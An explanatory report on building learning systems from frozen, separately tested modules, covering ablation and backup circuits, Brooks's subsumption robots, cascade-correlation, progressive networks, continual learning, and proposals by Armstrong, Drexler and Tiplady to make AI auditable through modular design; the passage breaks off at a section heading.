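# Building AI from modules that can be marked complete, and whether this helps engineers audit what the system knows

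## What it means to declare part of a learning system complete

Modular design means building a system from parts that engineers can make, test and replace separately. Most large software works this way. Learning systems fit the pattern less easily because their abilities come from data, not from a written specification. Researchers have still tried it since the 1980s, first with robots and more recently with language models. They train a part, test it, stop changing it, and go on to the next. One hope is that this makes the system easier to audit. If every part has a stated job and no longer changes, engineers might be able to tell what the system knows, and which part holds that knowledge, by examining one part at a time.

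The idea of marking modules complete has no single author, and "complete" has no settled meaning. Much of the disagreement about whether the approach works concerns what an engineer is claiming when she marks a module complete.

### Parameters, training and freezing

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error. Developers design this procedure, but not the mechanisms it produces in the network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of attempts to explain networks from their inner workings, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers need not understand these mechanisms, and almost never do.

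A parcel-sorting machine might use two networks. One reads the address from a photograph of the label and outputs it as text, and the other uses that text to pick a chute. Each network is a module, meaning a part with its own parameters or code, a stated job, and a defined route for inputs and outputs. The text passed between them is the interface.

Engineers could train the two modules separately, the reader on photographs with known addresses and the chooser on typed addresses with known chutes. Or they could use end-to-end training, which adjusts all parts together to reduce one error measured at the final output, in this case the choice of a wrong chute. End-to-end training directly targets the error that matters to the depot, but it doesn't require the signal between the modules to remain a plain address. Separate training is often necessary anyway. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues,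 2021) lists the usual reasons: an outside supplier owns one of the models, some models need retraining every few hours and others hardly ever, or the error signal cannot pass backwards through one of the parts.

Freezing a module means excluding its parameters from further training. Ablating a module means switching it off or deleting it to see what the system loses.

A knowledge audit tries to establish what a system can do or has learned, and what it has not learned. The gaps are hard to find because a good score is evidence of little beyond performance on the questions tested. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that benchmark scores capture only surface competence, because two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle shortcuts. They would like auditors to examine mechanisms too,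 but concede that many current explanations of mechanisms are too unstable to rely on. Auditing by module is an intermediate approach that applies ordinary tests to smaller pieces of the system, in the hope that the results will be more informative.

### Modules that designers build and modules that training produces

A designer divided the parcel sorter into modules before training began. Other built-in schemes are more elaborate, such as mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) contrasts work on built-in modules with the search for emergent ones, in which researchers train an undivided network and then check whether it has formed modules.

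Emergent modules come without a specification. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) describes groups of neurons (units that each compute one number from their inputs) in a Qwen model with three billion parameters. When the researchers asked for ten groups, one seemed to correspond to algorithmic programming. When they asked for twenty, that group split into narrower ones, such as code analysis and debugging. Language models named each group by summarising the text that activated it most strongly. The groups may well be real, but an auditor would have to decide how many there are before marking one complete.

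Structural modularity differs from functional specialisation. Structural modularity is visible in the wiring, as many or strong connections within parts and few or weak ones between them. Functional specialisation is a division of labour that only tests or interventions can show, and it comes in degrees. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses "specialisation" when a function consistently recruits only a sub-component of the system, and "modularity" when this is very pronounced. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built small networks to compare structure with function, and found that structural modularity does not in general guarantee specialisation.

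Testing for specialisation is fiddly even in a toy network. In an earlier preprint, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) trained a network of two modules on a joint task. They then froze everything except one readout (the last layer, which turns a module's activity into an answer) and retrained it on a narrower job to see whether the module held the information that job required. They first had to narrow the channel to five neurons, because with the full channel the readout could do the job very well even when the module's internal weights were random, so a high score would not have shown that the module had learned anything.

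### Five claims inside one word

An engineer who marks a module complete may be making any of five claims. The division is this report's own.

1. The module is fixed.
2. It does its stated job.
3. It contains nothing else of importance.
4. Its knowledge is not duplicated elsewhere.
5. Its test results still hold once it is connected to the rest.

These properties are independent. Suppose an address reader has all five defects. It is still in training, it gets a third of labels wrong, it has learned the handwriting of regular senders, the chute chooser holds a second copy of its street names, and its score drops when it moves from the test bench to the depot's camera. Engineers can fix any one of these defects and leave the other four. Freezing the reader stops it from changing but doesn't make it more accurate. Training it on more examples raises its accuracy, but it keeps changing. If they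 train the handwriting out of it, or remove the street names from the chooser, it will still misread labels. If they fit the test bench with the depot's camera, the reader will score equally poorly in both places.

The easiest claim to check about a module is that it is frozen, since an engineer only has to compare its stored numbers with an earlier copy. But freezing a module doesn't keep its outputs the same, because it still gives new outputs when new inputs arrive, and its inputs change whenever someone changes the part before it.

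How well we can tell whether a part does its stated job depends on the test. Lee and colleagues give the example of natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Popular datasets for this task had enough regularities that models could get the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences, so they could pass without judging how the sentences were related. Sometimes the test data can't show which job a part does. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to doctors and one that responds to men will look the same.

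Testing a module on its stated job cannot show that it contains nothing else of importance. The address reader could score 99% on addresses whether or not it also recognised handwriting. A tidy interface cannot show this either, because a signal can carry more information than its label states, a problem known as leakage.

Ablation, which means removing a part to see whether an ability goes with it, can mislead when the ability is duplicated, because other parts may make up for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a well-known case in GPT-2 small, an old and modest language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands someone a drink, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) help write that name. Removing all three changes the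 model's margin in favour of the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three together with those eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added up. The paper also proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part, however carefully one measures each part of the intact model.

Researchers now dispute whether the backups are dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually reduced the signal from an important component instead of deleting it. A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal falls to some threshold, then respond abruptly. Instead, the response was close to a straight line for 68 of the 81 directions (small units of the network's computation, such as single neurons) that they examined across four models judging true and false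 statements. Of those 68, 52 pushed against the main component and 16 worked with it. In the Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads they could reach followed a straight line, and all seven pushed against the main component. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the compensating parts had been pushing against the main component all along, and that removing it only ended that opposition.

Ablating a single module understates how much it matters if a dormant backup then takes over, or if another part stops suppressing the ability. The backup is something like a second copy of the knowledge, but the part that was suppressing the ability need not hold a copy of anything. So an auditor who removes a module and sees the ability survive cannot yet tell whether the knowledge was stored twice.

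### An upgrade to the parcel sorter

The remaining claim is that each module's test results still hold after the modules are connected. For example, suppose the reader gets 99% of addresses right, and the chooser picks the right chute for 98% of correctly read addresses. If a misread address always sends the parcel to the wrong chute, the sorter is right about 97% of the time (0.99 × 0.98). If some parcels with misread addresses reach the right chute by luck, the total rises by at most one percentage point.

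Now a supplier offers a new reader, also 99% accurate. It writes "St" for "Street" and "Rd" for "Road", and its test rightly counts these as correct. But the chooser was trained on addresses spelled out in full, and it is right only 90% of the time on abbreviated ones. With the new reader, the sorter's accuracy falls to 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, about 89%. In a depot that handles 10,000 parcels a day, the number sent to the wrong chute rises from roughly 300 to roughly 1,090.

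The reader still scores 99% on its own test, and the unchanged chooser still scores 98% on its test of fully spelled addresses. Neither record shows the 90% they score together, because neither test covered the combination. The chooser's mark of completion was valid only while the reader stayed the same. Rerunning the chooser's test on the new reader's output would have caught the fault in an afternoon, but someone has to know to do this after every upstream change.

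Retraining the chooser would probably fix the parcel sorter, but it would mean reopening a finished module, and retraining does not always work. Wu and colleagues studied a system of the kind found in self-driving cars, in which one model estimates distances from a pair of cameras and others use the estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. They replaced the distance model with a better one, which reduced the average error on that model's own test from 1.28 to 1.21, and retrained the detectors. One car detector's precision score still fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new distance model was more accurate close up but less accurate far away, where most cars are.

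The pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, even though Wu and colleagues scored it only on people within 20 metres, the range in which the distance estimates had improved. They suspected that noisier data on distant pedestrians had harmed its training. When they trained it on nearby pedestrians alone, the better distance model raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20.

More accurate distances generally help (with perfect ones the car detector reached 68.06), but a partial improvement can make the whole system worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a specification. A well-designed software module has a specification that other modules can rely on, while a learned model behaves however training shaped it, and the next model comes to depend on that behaviour, including the mistakes. In one of their constructed examples, two models make opposite errors that a third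 has learned to cancel out, and correcting one of the two makes the result worse.

### Why dense networks resist division

The boundary at least exists in the parcel sorter. Many language models are dense networks, in which every input passes through all the parameters, so an auditor must find the parts before testing them. Sharkey and colleagues consider the units of the architecture (neurons, attention heads and layers) as candidates for these parts and reject all three. Single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things. Layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to spread across more than one. These units do not correspond one to one with functions, so freezing or testing layer 12 would not freeze or test any particular piece of knowledge.

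The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is possible if few features are active at once. Researchers have tried to separate the features by training a small additional network to re-express the activity as a few active entries from a very large dictionary. This loses much of the original information. Sharkey and colleagues report in their review that when researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million entries into GPT-4, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They consider how to divide a network correctly an open question, and they find no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

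Saha and colleagues (2026) soften this by arguing that functions can be separate even where neurons are mixed, provided that each function uses its own combination of neurons. Their standard is the double dissociation, borrowed from the study of brain injuries: one intervention damages task A and spares task B, and another does the reverse. In a small network trained on several cognitive tasks, removing neurons scored 0.00 on their index of separation between two of the tasks, while removing suitable combinations of neurons scored 0.47. In small language models (1.5 billion parameters at most), they separated grammar from meaning, but they checked only whether similar sentences landed near each other, not whether the model lost an ability. The activity left over after the split could also hold information relevant to the tasks, apparently shared or redundant, which makes it harder to show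 that knowledge sits in one place.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested abilities in six dense models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. On average, two tasks shared 12.9% of these neurons if they came from the same domain and 3.0% if they came from different domains. Disrupting one task's neurons reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

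| Neurons disrupted | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is good evidence that dense networks specialise to some extent without being designed to, but the boundaries between domains are not firm. The domains share the same layers, and language is separated much more cleanly than social reasoning. A domain like "physical reasoning" is also much too broad to serve as a specification that an engineer could test and sign off.

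The alternative is to train networks that are easier to separate into parts. Sharkey and colleagues survey several ways of doing this, including sparser activity, sparser connections and explicit pressure towards modularity. Many of the networks trained to have interpretable activity performed worse than ordinary ones, and superposition still returned.

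## Robots and neural networks built by freezing finished parts

The parcel sorter's accuracy fell because a supplier changed a part that another part depended on. An obvious precaution is to stop changing parts once they work. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this a rule in the 1980s for robots with hand-written controllers, and other researchers later applied it to neural networks. How well the rule protects a frozen part depends on what can still affect that part from outside.

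### A lowest layer that nobody alters

Most mobile robots of the time were built as a chain of parts. One processed the sensor readings, the next built a map, and others planned a route and drove the motors. The robot could not run until every part existed, and later changes to one part could force changes in the parts next to it.

Brooks (1985), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, divided the controller by behaviour instead. He listed eight levels of competence, starting with avoiding contact with objects (level 0), wandering without hitting anything (level 1) and exploring (level 2). He planned to build a complete controller for level 0, debug it thoroughly and never alter it, then add a layer for level 1, and so on. He called this a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can take over, or subsume, the role of a lower one.

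Level 0 had six modules, each a small program that moved between a few states as messages arrived. Sonar turned echoes into a map of nearby obstacles. Feelforce treated each obstacle as pushing the robot away with a force that fell with the square of the distance. It then added up these forces, and if the total was large enough, Runaway sent a command to Turn. Turn rotated the robot and passed the heading to Forward, which drove it. Collide stopped the robot when something was directly ahead.

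Level 1 added two modules. Wander generated a new heading every ten seconds or so. Avoid combined that heading with the force from Feelforce, so the robot roughly followed the heading while steering around obstacles. Brooks wired Avoid into the input of Turn, a level 0 module, so that its commands would reach the wheels. A message on such a wire replaces the module's normal input for a preset time. Brooks called this suppression. (Inhibition blocks a module's output without replacing it.) While Avoid was sending commands, Runaway kept running but its commands had no effect.

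Level 2 used the same mechanism one layer up. It waited until the robot was idle, stopped Wander from moving it, looked for a corridor of free space, and then sent Avoid a heading along that corridor instead of the random ones. If a higher layer stalls, its suppression lapses and the layers below resume control, so the robot should still behave sensibly, though it will do less.

The 1985 memo tested this only on a simulated robot. The simulation included noisy sonar, echoes that bounced off several walls, and errors of up to 5% in every turn and movement. With levels 0 and 1, the robot wandered without hitting anything. The vision module that was meant to find corridors for level 2 did not exist yet, so a stand-in module supplied exact descriptions of two corridors. The robot avoided an obstacle on the way, reached its goals approximately, and went back to wandering. Brooks's journal version,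 *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), added tests on a physical robot.

The physical robot spent a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room. It hit nothing, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow. Two people could herd it through a doorway. Under level 2, using sonar instead of vision, it usually reached its chosen spot even when people walked in front of it. Sometimes a sonar error put the goal behind a wall, and the robot stopped where the pull of the goal balanced the push of the wall. It stayed there until level 2 detected that the robot was idle and looked for another corridor.

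This is a respectable demonstration, but it has no count of trials and no comparison with another controller. It also shows the limits of "never alter". In the original level 0, Runaway steered the robot away from trouble and Collide stopped it. Once Avoid overrides Runaway, only Collide, of the two, still works as it did when Brooks debugged the layer. Although nobody has edited level 0, its old test no longer describes how the robot avoids obstacles, and the evidence that the combined robot was safe came from running it.

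### Layers that reach into one another

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), a survey of robot controllers, quotes Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who experimented with the subsumption architecture in 1991 and found it "not sufficiently modular". Upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers cannot design the layers independently, and the upper layers become more and more complex. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle itself, meant redesigning the whole controller.

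Brooks's rule forbids changes to the low-level behaviours, but it can't prevent changes to the vehicle. If someone fits different wheels or a better sonar, level 0 may need adjusting, and by then several layers have wires running into the middle of it. The architecture therefore makes level 0 hard to change even when leaving it alone may be unsafe.

Brooks's remedy was to reduce or eliminate direct messages between behaviours and have them "communicate through the world". One behaviour might drive the robot up to a table, and another, with no direct connection to the first, might start reaching whenever the sensors detected a table. Hartley and Pipitone found this useful in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world could mean different things depending on context. For example, a robot beside a table may have come to pick up a cup, or it may have just put one down. They also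 disputed the ranking of layers, arguing that the low level should sometimes override the high one.

The later record is mixed. Gat considers Herbert, a robot that fetched soda cans from offices, the high point of the approach. Its abilities were impressive, but he found no record of it completing a retrieval without a fault. Tooth and Rocky III, which used a different layered design, collected small objects and ran dozens of trials without failing. Their higher layers gave the lower layers input or advice instead of replacing the lower layers' results. I would not put much weight on the comparison, because Herbert had a much harder job, as Gat says, and Gat had developed a competing architecture.

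The difference in interfaces still matters when marking a layer complete. A lower layer that receives advice computes its own output, so a test of that layer can treat the advice as one more input. In Brooks's design, by contrast, a higher layer can replace a signal partway through the lower layer's computation. Gat also argues that routines which never fail are impossible on real robots, and so recommends that low-level routines detect their own failures. Failure detection would be a sensible addition to the specification of any finished module.

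### Cascade-correlation: freezing one unit at a time

Brooks's modules were short programs, so an engineer could read level 0 to find out what it did. Freezing a learned part keeps it from changing, but an engineer can't read it in the same way because nobody wrote it.

Fahlman and Lebiere (1990), in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, used freezing to speed up training. In ordinary training all the parameters change at once, so each hidden unit (a neuron between the inputs and the outputs) has to adapt to others that are still changing, which they called the moving target problem. Their method starts with no hidden units and proceeds as follows.

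1. Train the connections from the inputs to the outputs until the error stops falling.
2. Create a candidate unit that reads all the inputs and all existing hidden units, but is not yet connected to the outputs.
3. Adjust the candidate's input weights until its activity matches the remaining error as closely as possible.
4. Install the unit, freeze its input weights, and retrain all the connections to the outputs.
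5. Repeat from step 2 until the error is small enough.

In step 3, the training procedure maximises

$$S = \sum_o \left| \sum_p (V_p - \bar{V})(E_{p,o} - \bar{E}_o) \right|$$

Here $V_p$ is the candidate unit's activity on training example $p$, $E_{p,o}$ is the error left at output $o$ on that example, and the bars denote averages over all examples. The inner sum is far from zero when the unit's activity consistently rises or falls as the error rises. The formula takes the absolute value because both directions are useful. If the activity rises with the error, for example, step 4 can give the unit a negative connection to the output and cancel some of that error.

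The main test was the two-spirals problem, in which a network must assign 194 points to one of two interlocking spirals. Fahlman and Lebiere ran their method 100 times, choosing each new hidden unit from a pool of eight candidates. Every run succeeded, taking an average of 1,700 epochs (passes through the training examples), compared with 8,000 for the best earlier result. The reduction in arithmetic steps was larger, from 438 million to about 19 million. The finished networks had 12 to 19 hidden units, with an average of 15.2.

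Success here meant classifying the training points themselves. Between those points, one network's output was smooth for the first turn and a half of the spiral and lumpy further out. A separate experiment did test new cases, in which the network had to judge whether a string of ten binary digits contained an odd number of ones. After training on half of the 1,024 possible strings, it got 96% of the others right, and after training on a quarter, it got 90%.

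A frozen unit is attractive to an auditor because everything upstream of it is frozen too. The unit reads only the raw inputs and older units, so it will always respond to a given input in the same way. The chute chooser in the parcel sorter lacked this protection because its input came from a reader that someone could replace.

But the unit's effect on the final answer can still grow, shrink or reverse, because step 4 retrains the output connections whenever a new unit is added. The unit also has no stated job beyond reducing the error that remained when it was added. Fahlman and Lebiere note that in a network with several outputs, a single unit can serve two purposes, matching the error at one output and the opposite of the error at another. They report how many units each network needed, but not what the units detect.

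### Progressive networks: a new column for each task

A network that learns a second task usually gets much worse at the first, because training overwrites the parameters that the first task relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning is the study of how to avoid it. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, avoided it by giving each task its own stack of layers, called a column. They froze each column when training on its task ended, and the next column could read from it.

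The activity of layer $i$ in column $k$ is

$$h_i^{(k)} = f\left( W_i^{(k)} h_{i-1}^{(k)} + \sum_{j<k} U_i^{(k:j)} h_{i-1}^{(j)} \right)$$

The first term applies the weights $W$ to the layer below in the same column, as in an ordinary network. The second term adds signals from the layer below in every earlier column $j$, through separate weights $U$. The function $f$ sets negative values to zero. Training on task $k$ adjusts only the $W$ and $U$ of column $k$. Signals run only from older columns to newer ones, so the first column still plays the first game exactly as it did before.

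Rusu and colleagues tested the design on video games. They measured learning by the area under the learning curve, where 100% is the score of a single-column network trained from scratch on the new game alone. The averages for altered versions of Pong and for a set of other Atari games are below.

| Network | Pong variants | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| One column trained on an earlier game, only its output layer retrained | 35% | 41% |
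| One column trained on an earlier game, all of it retrained | 181% | 133% |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 134% | 96% |
| Two columns, the first trained on an earlier game and frozen | 209% | 132% |
| Three columns, the first two trained and frozen | 222% | 140% |

The random column is a control that separates the benefit of what the first column had learned from the benefit of a larger network. On Atari games, freezing the old column and adding a new one worked about as well as retraining the old one, and it preserved performance on the old game. Training only a new output layer on frozen features worked badly, so the new column still has a lot to learn.

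Rusu and colleagues also measured how much a new column relied on the old ones. In one method, they added random noise to a single layer of a single column and recorded how far the score dropped. In the other, which was faster, they calculated how much a small change in each feature's activity would alter the probability of the network's chosen action. They squared that sensitivity, averaged it over many moments of play, and divided by the total across columns to get each column's share of the influence. The two methods gave similar results.

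When the game changed from ordinary Pong to a mirror-image version, the new column reused the old column's two visual layers but largely relearned the layer above them, understandably, since the ball and paddle were now in different places. For a zoomed-in version, the network reused the lowest visual layer and learned new features above it. It appeared to rely on only one feature in that lowest layer, a filter that seemed sufficient to detect both the ball's motion and the paddle's position.

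Reusing more of the old columns did not always help. The old columns improved results in eight of twelve Atari target games and hurt them in two. In the worst result, the new column relied entirely on the old columns' visual layers and learned no visual features of its own. Rusu and colleagues suggest that the old features may lead training quickly to a poor solution, or may be good enough that the network stops exploring. In either case, a part that works well for its original task can still harm the next one.

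The design has two practical drawbacks. Every task adds a column, so the network keeps growing. Rusu and colleagues found that the networks used only a fraction of the added capacity, and less of it as columns accumulated. Someone also has to specify the task so that the network uses the right column.

### What freezing protects in current continual learning

Few developers today would add a full column to a language model for every task, and newer versions of the idea add fewer weights. *CP-MoE* (2026) notes that many methods add a new LoRA branch for each task and freeze the earlier branches. LoRA leaves a large model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) accepts that progressive networks provably prevent forgetting, but objects that they keep growing without consolidating what they have learned.

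Freezing finished modules can prevent a large amount of forgetting. *CRMA* (2026) fine-tuned language models on one subject area after another. With ordinary training, the error on earlier subjects rose by an average of 351%, and on legal text by 593%. With a frozen main model and a separate module for each subject, the drift was zero by construction. The paper's proposed method lets the shared part keep learning within limits, but it improved learning by only 2% over the frozen version. One earlier version in the paper's table has an excellent forgetting score of −2.0%, but according to a note in the table, a bug had frozen the model. A forgetting score is therefore not very informative without a measure of new learning, because a model that learns nothing will also score well.

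Freezing only part of a dense network gives less protection, unless the frozen layers come first. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) froze the bottom layers, which have no trainable layers beneath them, and substantially reduced forgetting. Retraining on stored examples of the old task still worked significantly better.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) argues that freezing "is not special". The researchers froze different parts of a model while teaching it new facts. Whichever part they froze, how much the model forgot depended on how many new facts it learned. If that holds generally, reduced forgetting after a partial freeze is poor evidence that the frozen part stored the old knowledge. Self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to its own earlier outputs, limited forgetting just as well without sacrificing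 new learning.

A preserved part is useless if inputs stop reaching it. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) points out that methods which isolate parameters by task struggle when nobody supplies the task label, because the system has no built-in way to choose the right pathway. A learned router can choose the pathway, but training on a second task can corrupt the rule that sent the first task's inputs to the right expert, even though the expert stays intact. *MoB* (2025) calls this "gater forgetting."

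Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning*, show that adding a part can disrupt a system even when its existing parts are frozen. Suppose a router scores two frozen experts 2 and 1 on a picture. The standard formula converts these scores into weights of 73% and 27%. Engineers then add a third expert for new kinds of picture, and the router scores it 2 on the old picture. The weights become 42%, 16% and 42%. The old experts' outputs are unchanged, but 42% of the mixture now comes from an expert that never trained on that kind of picture. To preserve the routing as well as the experts, Guo and colleagues record how the router treated each old class and penalise departures from that record, including any weight given to newer experts.

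Experts that stay trainable add a second source of forgetting. In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that handles images and text on eight tasks in turn, and separated changes in the router from changes in the experts. As the model learned later tasks, the way the router distributed the first task's test inputs among the experts drifted further from the original. Retraining only the router on the first task, without undoing the later changes to the experts, did not restore the original accuracy. Freezing the experts would prevent the forgetting caused by changes in them, but engineers would still need to test the routing separately.

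### What an engineer can sign off

Suppose a column learns Pong, and an engineer then freezes it and records its score. If the parameters still match her copy a year later, and the same inputs still reach the column by the same route with nothing overriding its signals, she does not have to repeat the test to check for drift. This saves work in a system with dozens of parts, and it is one reason some researchers want frozen components in more advanced AI.

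Her record still contains only a Pong score, not a list of what the column encodes, and neither freezing method requires anyone to write one. The sensitivity measurements come closest to such a list, but they show which features the next column uses, so a feature that no later task has needed would barely show up in them. Freezing does not reduce leakage either. Researchers were able to describe even the Pong filter only because they looked for it after training, in a game simple enough for them to guess what it detected.

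## Proposals to build safer AI from separately checked modules

Some writers propose making AI safer by building it from finished parts that engineers can check one at a time. They expect future systems to be powerful enough to do serious harm and too opaque for anyone to examine as a whole. Progressive networks freeze finished columns for a different reason, to preserve a network's skills. The safety proposals come from a technical report and several online discussions, and none includes an experiment.

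### Separate modules for motivation, knowledge and language

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, suggested dividing an AI into clearly designated pieces. One would hold the system's motivation, and others would estimate probabilities, model the outside world and understand language. Stuart Armstrong, who discussed AI safety with Drexler at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the idea in a 2015 post, *Intelligence modules*, before Drexler published it.

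Armstrong was interested in modules partly for a practical reason: an AI often has to make estimates that people would find useful if they could access them separately. With a separate probability estimator, for instance, engineers could check how likely a plan was to succeed without relying on the part of the AI pursuing the plan. They could also reduce each module to a smaller, weaker version that they could understand. In one scenario, an opaque AI designs its own successor as a set of such modules.

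Armstrong's main worry was that a module might contain more than its name suggests. A language module could turn out to be a general reasoner with the goal of understanding language. He also worried that modules might fit one another too closely, so that the language module works perfectly but only inside one AI. He listed possible remedies:

- Make each module as short a program as its job allows (Drexler's original main idea).
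- Start with an AI that is already modular, and track how its modules change as it becomes more intelligent.
- Have the AI expand a module to make it more transparent, without adding any functions.
- Check that the relation between a module's inputs and outputs is about as complex as its job.
- Add noise and bugs, and alter the modules a little, so that each has to work without relying on the exact details of its neighbours.
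- Require that giving a module other abilities would take many changes to its program.
- Require that a module does worse if the world changes substantially, but not if the same information arrives in a very different form.
- Ask for statistical accuracy instead of perfect performance, and use other standard methods against overfitting, with care that they don't push modules towards general ability.

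Other remedies would have the AI design its modules as if engineers were going to connect them to modules from other AIs with different goals, or as if an AI with the opposite goals could flip a limited number of bits in them. The opponent could then easily take over a general reasoner inside a module, which gives the designing AI a reason to leave it out.

The requirement about a changed world is the closest of these to a test engineers could run now. They could give an English parser text in an invented language, with enough examples to learn from. A narrow parser should keep failing, while a general reasoner should improve. Armstrong presented the list as a beginning and asked readers for suggestions. He did not say how to count the changes that separate one ability from another, which is the hard part of that remedy.

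### Controlling what goes into a module

Drexler (2015) developed a fuller version about a month later in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. He assumed that AI systems can already improve themselves rapidly, that nobody understands their contents, that commercial pressure ensures people will use them, and that no full solution to the dangers is ready. He then described how to get useful specialist systems out of them.

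1. Use the AI to rewrite itself as the smallest system that can still learn a broad range of subjects.
2. Give this compact learner general practice in learning, from controlled material.
3. Teach separate copies separate specialties, such as proving theorems or designing aircraft, and control what each copy sees.
4. If necessary, shrink each specialist again, keeping only what its own tasks require. This can remove its ability to learn.
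5. Connect the specialists through fixed interfaces that carry only the terms of their field, such as equations or engineering specifications.
6. Start each new task from the same saved state, so that specialists don't accumulate information from one task to the next.

MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of simplicity based on how short a complete description can be. Drexler writes the first step as an operation with three inputs:

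$$\text{Improve}(\text{initial AI},\ \text{initial AI},\ \text{metric}(\text{tasks},\ \text{min-MDL})) \rightarrow \text{distilled AI}$$

The first input is the system that does the rewriting, and the second is the system it rewrites, which in this case is the same system. The third is the standard for success, which requires the new system to pass the learning tasks and be as small as possible.

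Shrinking a learner should remove specific facts, because they take up space and a good learner can acquire them later. Infants, for example, can learn any language without knowing any vocabulary at the start. A system can't work out Chinese vocabulary by reasoning alone, so a learner that has never seen a dictionary and is too small to contain one won't know Chinese. Drexler calls controlling a system's inputs in this way "knowledge metering".

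This may be the most useful idea in the report for a knowledge audit. Even if nobody can read a compact learner's parameters, a complete record of what went into it can support the claim that it lacks a whole subject, which tests alone cannot support. Developers of today's large language models would find it hard to make such a claim because they train their models on enormous collections of general text.

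### Standard components that change slowly

Paul Tiplady's proposal depends more on economics. He argued that as AI systems grow, the benefits of training everything together may no longer justify relearning basic abilities such as vision. Companies would then use standard components for vision, spatial reasoning or working memory, perhaps built into custom chips. A competitor that did without them would need either its own way of making chips or several orders of magnitude more computing power.

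If the whole industry used the same few components, researchers would have time to test them thoroughly and work out how they function. It is much harder to test a model that its developer may retrain at any moment. A component built into a chip's hardware can't be changed at all, but this has the same drawback as Brooks's lowest layer: nobody could quickly correct a flaw discovered after the chip was in thousands of products.

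Researchers could test the idea in software before anyone makes a chip. They could train one vision network, put it in two systems with different goals, and measure how much training this saves. The Atari results for progressive networks are a rough precedent. Reusing a frozen column there did little harm but gave no clear advantage.

### The argument that these proposals share

Put together, the proposals amount to an argument with four premises:

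1. Engineers can cut the system into parts with stated jobs.
2. They can judge each part alone.
3. Their judgement still holds after they join the parts.
4. The part that joins the others is too small to hide a duplicate of one.

If all four are true, checking the parts is enough to check the whole. Only Tiplady relies on the size of the joining part, but any design that connects its modules with a trained network needs some assurance about that network.

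### Whether the parts stay separate

A designer can draw boundaries between modules anywhere, but keeping them limits what the modules can share. According to the efficiency argument against modularity, a system works better when its parts share information freely, so training all the parts together favors mixing their functions.

A delivery robot might have a world model, which describes its surroundings, and a motivation module, which favours parcels arriving intact. If engineers train the two together, the world model may learn to sort objects by whether they break and to ignore their colour. This is efficient, because a neutral world model would have to support every possible way of sorting objects. But the world model's categories then encode part of the robot's goal, and an engineer who reads only the motivation module will miss that part. A planner that learns from the same error signal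 will also pick up habits that suit the goal, and may keep them if someone later replaces the motivation module.

Human programmers also blur the boundaries between modules. One function in the MySQL database runs for almost every query that reads data. After some twenty years of optimisation, it has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. It probably works correctly, but nobody could divide it into parts whose purposes are simple to describe.

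Drexler does offer precedents showing that a division of labour can support very broad abilities, including the visual and motor areas of the brain, engineering teams, market economies and large modular programs. They are weaker evidence about what each part contains. Apart from the software, most of these systems have parts that can do much more than their stated jobs. A structural engineer on a team, for example, can also lie, plan a holiday or learn chemistry.

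Engineers can avoid the mixing by training modules separately and accepting some loss of performance. Tiplady's economic argument, if correct, would make that loss affordable. Otherwise the likely result of joint training is a system that is modular to a degree, like the dense language models in which researchers found overlapping groups of neurons. (Whether separately wired modules learn separate jobs at all is a question for experiments, and a later section describes them.)

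### Whether an engineer can judge a part alone

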